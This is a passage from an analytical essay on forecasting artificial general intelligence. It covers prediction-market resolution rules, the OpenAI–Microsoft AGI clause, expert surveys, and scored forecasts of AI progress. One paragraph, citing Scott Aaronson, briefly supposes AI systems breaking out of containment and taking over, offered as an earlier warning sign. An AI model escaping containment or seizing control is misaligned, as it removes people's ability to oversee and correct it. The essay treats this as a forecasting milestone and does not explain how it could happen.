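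This shouldn't count under Kalshi's rules, because Brockman never said that OpenAI had achieved AGI and passed up a direct invitation to say so. Polymarket's rules leave more room for argument, because Brockman is an official representative and some of the press reported his remarks as a declaration. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) presented his hedged feeling about an era as a statement of fact in its headline. A trader holding Yes shares could cite such headlines as credible reporting. The better reading is still No, because reporters can only confirm an announcement that OpenAI has made.

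Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, was less careful. On September 8, Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that Huang had said "AGI has arrived". His statement doesn't satisfy either kind of contract, because he was praising another company's system, OpenAI's Astra. He also had an obvious interest in it, since OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's chips, with 400,000 more on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was his second such declaration of the year. The second would be news only if the first had been wrong, and in that case it is unclear what had changed in his standard.

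Two markets can easily settle such a dispute differently. *It's Not on the House*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, describes one over the rapper Cardi B's brief appearance in the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show. She danced and mouthed lyrics but had no microphone. Traders had bet more than $47 million on Kalshi's market for the show's performers. Polymarket decided that she had performed and paid out on Yes, while Kalshi interpreted its own rules more conservatively. They disagreed even though everyone could watch the same few seconds of video and "perform" is much easier to define than "AGI".

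Another weakness of betting on announcements is that an executive can decide who wins by choosing whether to say "the AGI era" or "we have achieved AGI." These markets can be large, and The Information reported that bets on the release of one OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. A rise in the price could mean that AI has improved, or that someone has advance knowledge of an announcement.

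### What the word was worth to OpenAI and Microsoft

The sums on prediction markets are small compared with what was once at stake between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under their original agreement, if OpenAI's board had declared that AGI had arrived, Microsoft would have lost access to everything OpenAI built afterwards.

The $100 billion profit test that the companies reportedly agreed on in 2023 made such a declaration much harder. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it also depends on competition. If two companies built identical systems and competed until neither made much money, neither would have AGI by this test, while a single company with the same system and no competitors might. OpenAI was nowhere near such profits during those years, so outsiders could learn almost nothing about its systems from the lack of a declaration under the contract.

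In a joint statement in October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft gave the verdict to an independent expert panel but made it less important. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The revenue-sharing payments would continue until the panel verified AGI, so both companies still had a large financial interest in the verdict. If OpenAI earned $40 billion a year and paid Microsoft 20% of it, a verdict at the end of 2027 instead of 2030 would save OpenAI $24 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount. An independent panel is better than a board with a stake in the answer, but without a published definition, its members would have had to choose one knowing that billions of dollars depended on their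 choice.

The companies removed this incentive in April 2026, when they stopped tying the payments to AGI. Miller (2026), in *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI*, noted that the price of a bet on the release of GPT-5.5 by June stayed at 100%. Traders evidently thought the companies had changed their contract but not their research plans.

The change makes Brockman's remarks in September harder to interpret. A year earlier, a statement by OpenAI's president that AGI had arrived could have started a dispute with Microsoft, and lawyers would presumably have wanted to review it first. By September 2026 it had no contractual effect and could help advertise a new product. Siegler concludes that "AGI" has become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one. This is probably too cynical as a complete explanation, because Astra's abilities were real. Still, a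 forecaster who counts how often executives say "AGI" would see a jump in 2026 even if the technology had not improved, because saying it now carried less risk.

Financial interests can also delay a declaration of AGI. Before the change, Microsoft stood to lose money from one, and a company in that position will tend to favour a demanding definition. Chipmakers gain from enthusiasm about AI, and a trader holding No shares gains from a strict reading of the question. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but a forecaster should give more weight to a verdict that goes against the speaker's interests.

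### Forecasts that nobody can score

All of these rules, however awkward, are better than none. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, made an "AGI 2027" prediction without defining AGI. When 2027 ends, supporters of the prediction will be able to point to systems that do a great deal of cognitive work, and critics will be able to point to whatever those systems still can't do.

Suppose someone gives such a prediction an 80% probability. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy in which lower is better, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If AGI counts as having arrived, the forecaster gets (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, which is excellent. If it doesn't, they get 0.8², or 0.64, which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50%. Readers who agree on all the facts about the machines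 can still assign different scores if they define AGI differently.

Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor did better in 2002, when they bet $20,000 on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. They agreed on detailed rules for the judges, the length of the interviews and the pass mark, so they will be able to tell who won even if one of them comes to think the test was a poor measure of intelligence.

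A good question about AGI specifies whether the event is a machine having an ability, somebody demonstrating it, or a company announcing it. Many question writers leave this unclear. If the question is about the ability, somebody has to be responsible for testing it. The simplest way is to set aside money for a test on fixed dates, so that "no" means a system tried and failed. If no test takes place, forecasters should record "untested" rather than "no".

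Choosing the pass mark takes some arithmetic before the test. Suppose 100 judges each talk to one person and one machine, and the machine passes if at least 40 judges mistake it for the person. A perfect imitator would pass 98% of the time, and a machine that fools 30% of judges would pass about 2% of the time. This solves the problem with the Loebner medal, mostly by using more judges.

Question writers should also avoid conditions that outsiders can't check, such as how many SAT exams a company used in training. Test questions written after the system's release would serve the same purpose. Question writers should specify which software and tools the system may use. For any test that might disappear, they need to name a substitute, or someone with no money on the result who will choose one.

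Finally, the rules should specify whether the date of a system's release or the date of its test counts. The release date is more informative about AI progress, but using it means a forecaster has to wait for late test results before concluding that no qualifying system was released in a given year. A question's author could allow two years for testing, for example, so that the result for 2029 becomes final at the end of 2031.

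Asking several versions of a question used to be often impractical, because each one needed its own crowd of forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria", and reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on traditional questions. Someone unsure what they mean by AGI could now ask AI forecasters about ten definitions in an afternoon. The spread between the answers would show how much of their uncertainty about the date comes from the choice of definition.

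## Surveys and scored forecasts: what fixed wording reveals

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about when machines will reach human level. Almost all of the questions have kept their original wording, so if the answers to those questions change between surveys, a forecaster can rule out a change in wording as the cause.

The researchers may still have changed how they read the main question, which asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts defines HLMI as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 a respondent would have imagined workers with search engines and spreadsheets. By late 2023 those workers might also have had ChatGPT, which would make them harder to beat.

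Unchanged wording is still the best control available. Another team ran a follow-up survey in 2019 but reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI. As AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes, much of the 2019 data therefore can't be compared directly with data from the other surveys.

### What the researchers answered

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each survey. The table shows the first three surveys, with the median dates for HLMI and for "full automation of labour", which AI Impacts asked about separately.

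| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Its 1,580 respondents also forecast a date for a major mathematical breakthrough, and that date was nearly thirty years too late.

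The median forecast for HLMI moved only from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in the 2022 survey, but six years without HLMI should by themselves have pushed it later. Suppose the 2016 respondents had put 5% on those six years and about 1% on each year around 2061. Ruling out those six years would have moved their median to 2063 or 2064. The 2022 respondents therefore expected HLMI somewhat sooner than they would have if non-arrival were the only thing that had changed the forecast. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) describes the same change as a wait that shrank from 45 years to 37.

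The jump of about twelve years between 2022 and 2023 is much larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, which probably explains a lot of it. But AI Impacts also widened the 2023 survey from two publication venues to six, so some of the change could come from asking different people. Alexander writes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that even in 2022, only about 6% of respondents had taken part in 2016, and the response rate was 17%.

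The published medians also depend on how the answers are analysed. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and an analyst fits a curve to each set and then combines the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. If three researchers give HLMI a 10%, 20% and 90% chance by 2050, the average is 40% but the middle answer is 20%, so a change of method between surveys could look like a change of opinion.

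### One event, two dates

Full automation of labour means that, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2023 survey, the median forecast for full automation came 69 years after the median for HLMI, even though the two sound almost the same. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

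*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says the date is later because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The definition requires only that the machines *could* be built, though some respondents may have read it as requiring deployment. The order of the questions may matter more. AI Impacts asked about full automation after questions about particular occupations, and someone who has just thought about a few real jobs may find it harder to imagine machines doing every job. Alexander suspects that many respondents had never thought about the question in these terms and made up an answer on the spot, so that small differences in wording had large effects.

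The gap between the two dates went from 77 years in the 2016 survey to 105 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Had it stayed constant, a forecaster could still have used either date to track changes in opinion. But between 2016 and 2022, HLMI moved two years earlier while full automation moved 26 years later, so a reporter could have written that researchers had become more optimistic or much more pessimistic, depending on the question. The 2023 survey is easier to interpret because both dates moved earlier.

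### Milestones that had already happened

AI Impacts also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or folding laundry. Alexander compared the dates that researchers gave in 2016 and 2022. Someone who learned nothing relevant in those six years should give roughly the same date both times, while someone who always thinks a task is ten years away will give a date six years later. The median change was three years, halfway between the two.

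Machines had already reached a few of the milestones by 2022. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat champion poker players, and three judges agreed that this met the milestone of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The 2022 respondents still expected that milestone in 2027. They also gave 2025 for two milestones that machines had reached in 2021.

Experts missed these arrivals even though the survey gave them the criterion in writing. Some respondents may have assumed that the survey wouldn't ask about something that had already happened. But they did no better on five milestones that they expected to take four to ten years and that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey. AI researchers in 2022 seem to have been poorly informed about what AI could already do or was about to do. Experts who overlooked a poker program could presumably also overlook the arrival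 of something as hard to define as AGI.

### A panel that answers again

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids one weakness of these surveys by surveying the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and a sample of the public.

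Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents the panel's eighth wave, from April and May 2026. AGI in this survey is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by how well people performed in 2025.
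- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Fixing the standard at 2025 human performance solves a problem with the HLMI question, because the standard doesn't rise as people get better tools. But a footnote to the same announcement defines the event as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, and the best person in a field is much harder to beat than someone at the 90th percentile.

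The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 is easy to misread, because it applies only if AGI arrives this century. To find the year by which an expert with these views gives AGI an even chance, let F be the share of that 80% that falls before a given year. Then

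0.8 × F = 0.5, so F = 0.625

That is around 2057, halfway between the 50% mark in 2050 and the 75% mark in 2065. The chance of AGI by 2039 is likewise 20% rather than 25%.

The panel also forecast how important AI would be by 2040, using the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale for ranking technologies. Electricity is at level 8, for technologies of the century, and agriculture is at level 9. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. These changes are fairly small, and although 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point, 11% lowered it by that much. But neither a new question nor new respondents can explain the changes in the averages.

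An earlier LEAP question shows how results can be misread. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for the state of AI in 2030. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by then, and critics objected that the panel had not given a probability. Someone certain that 30% of panelists will choose "rapid" should answer 30%. Someone who sees a 30% chance that every panelist will choose it might also answer 30%, even though the two expect very different futures. The Institute changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

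Critics also objected that the "slow" scenario already included a lot of progress, such as AI doing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. A member of the Institute replied that respondents only had to choose the *best* match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The AGI question in the eighth wave still relies on a panel vote, but respondents estimate the probability that more than half the panel will agree, which is a single yes-or-no event.

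### Scoring predictions with fixed criteria

Nobody can yet score the panel's dates for AGI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) looked instead at predictions, including his own, about particular tests and quantities. He found that most people had expected slower progress.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
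| LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

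Todd's two forecasts at the top of the table were already more optimistic than most. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The LEAP panel forecast the same figure in April and May 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

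Todd blames his mistakes partly on thinking in straight lines. A score that rises from 2% to 4% in a year looks as if it will be at 6% a year later. If it is doubling, it will be at 8%, and after three more years it will be at 64%. (Scores can't keep doubling as they get close to 100%, but the early stages of a benchmark often look like this.)

Forecasters were furthest off on mathematics. In the December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI's systems solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists the Riemann hypothesis among the problems that AI helped to resolve later that year.

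An event can come well before its median date without the forecast having been bad, so it helps to estimate how surprised these researchers should be. If they thought the chance was the same each year, an even chance over thirty years implies a yearly chance of

1 − 0.5^(1/30) = 2.3%

and about 4.5% over the first two years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, used an easier criterion, under which AI could also count by substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem. The median expert gave that a 60% chance by 2040, or about 6% a year on the same assumption. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027. One event to which people gave about 5% doesn't discredit a whole field's judgement, but it came together with a series of smaller misses in the same direction.

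Todd chose which forecasts to review, and some of his early ones were informal. Several of the measures are also benchmarks, which may not test the right ability. But forecasters also underestimated revenue and progress on open problems in mathematics, which don't have that weakness.

### The forecasts that were too fast

Other people predicted too much progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions and had resolved five by September 2026. One came true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four failed. They were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that, by the end of 2025, AI would write 90% of code, AI agents would join the workforce, and AI would be smarter than any human.

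The Ledger and Todd can both be right, because the Ledger looks for the most prominent predictions. Several came from the heads of AI companies, who Todd agrees were too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen. The Ledger's one success was also the prediction with the clearest criterion. For the prediction that agents would "join the workforce", someone had to decide what that meant, and a generous judge might have counted the programming agents of 2025.

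People also expected physical tasks and some games too soon. In 2016 AI researchers thought machines would fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2020. Neither had happened when Alexander graded the predictions in 2023. Todd thinks his prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

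Machines have therefore been earlier than forecast mainly on computer work that someone can check. They have been later than forecast on physical tasks and on replacing whole jobs, and most functional definitions of AGI give these more weight.

### When the label and the milestones disagree

Two forecasters can revise their estimates in opposite directions during the same year if one watches only for a declaration of AGI and the other watches only milestones. The forecaster who gave even odds to fast and slow progress, and thought half of all arrivals would not be labelled AGI, lowered the probability of fast progress to 42% when nobody declared AGI. Suppose they had also given AI a 30% chance of solving a Millennium problem by now if progress was fast and a 5% chance if it was slow. The solution alone would raise the probability of fast progress from 50% to 86%.

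To use both pieces of evidence, the forecaster multiplies the likelihood ratios:

(0.70 / 0.95) × (0.30 / 0.05) = 4.4

This gives the fast hypothesis 82%. But multiplying them assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, and they probably aren't. If machines can already solve Millennium problems, the lack of AGI is more surprising. If that lowers the 70% to 50%, the fast hypothesis falls to 76%. The milestone is still much stronger evidence than the missing declaration.

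In 2025 and 2026, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved later, while LEAP's experts and superforecasters came to expect AI to matter more. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares well-known forecasters who had published at least two dates under roughly similar definitions. During 2025, several moved their dates later and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. FutureSearch says some of the definitions match only loosely, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

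### Whether narrow successes count

Sceptics can reply that solving a mathematics problem is like winning at chess, which Deep Blue did without general intelligence. Even a long list of such successes might be very weak evidence of general ability.

One test of this reply is where people placed the milestone relative to HLMI before machines reached it. In 2016 researchers expected AI to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals in 2066, five years after HLMI. (These forecasts are inconsistent, because a machine that can do every task can prove theorems.) They evidently thought research mathematics was among the last things machines would learn. By September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists had signed a declaration, published in Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), saying that language models could solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics.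 Either HLMI is much closer than researchers thought in 2016, or mathematics is a worse guide to it. A forecaster should give some weight to both possibilities.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that he and his colleagues used to say they would start to worry about AI takeover when machines solved Millennium problems and broke out of containment. He criticizes people who said such things and now ask for the next milestone instead of worrying. His complaint is fair against anyone who named the milestone in advance. But those milestones were meant as warning signs of dangerous AI, and a system could be dangerous without matching people at most cognitive tasks.

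A better test is whether machines improve at many things together or only at a few. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on over 6,000 kinds of work task. Performance rose gradually across most tasks at once. They found little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly becomes good at small groups of tasks and stays bad at the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI's successes are isolated tricks.

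The study also shows that progress in mathematics is a misleading measure of general progress. On text-based tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to just over 70% in summer 2025, whereas the best score on FrontierMath rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months. Mertens and colleagues project that AI will complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030, but only at "minimally sufficient quality", and they chose tasks that language models could plausibly attempt. Their results don't cover physical work and provide little evidence about learning a job over several months.

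So narrow successes are some evidence of broader ability, but a forecaster should give little weight to success on a single benchmark and more weight when one general system does well at many unrelated things.

### A forecast revised on one capability

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, provides an example of updating a forecast without asking whether AGI has arrived. Its members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, revised the group's dates for a "Superhuman AI Researcher". A company has one when it would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

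The main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up coming from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Applying the 80% on a log scale gives about the same answer, since 2^0.8 is 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

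Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. All of them now think one will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They checked this in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up.

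There are good reasons for caution. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warned of possible errors. Their biggest single source was one report about one company, for which METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace plausible. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model may be wrong in ways that adjusting it won't fix, and they say they could not reach strong conclusions about what went wrong.

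They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. LEAP defines AGI in fairly similar terms, but its experts gave it only a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. The LEAP experts answered before METR's report and the Navier–Stokes proof, which may explain part of the difference. The rest is probably a real disagreement about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise found that people with similar training and the same data often disagree widely even when they share a definition.

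The AI Futures Project's forecast will also be unusually easy to hold against the group if 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher. But outsiders may not know whether one exists, since the criterion depends on what a company would prefer, which the company may not disclose. The group could make the forecast easier to check by naming in advance some results that outsiders could see, such as how much research a laboratory completes after its human researchers stop choosing the experiments.
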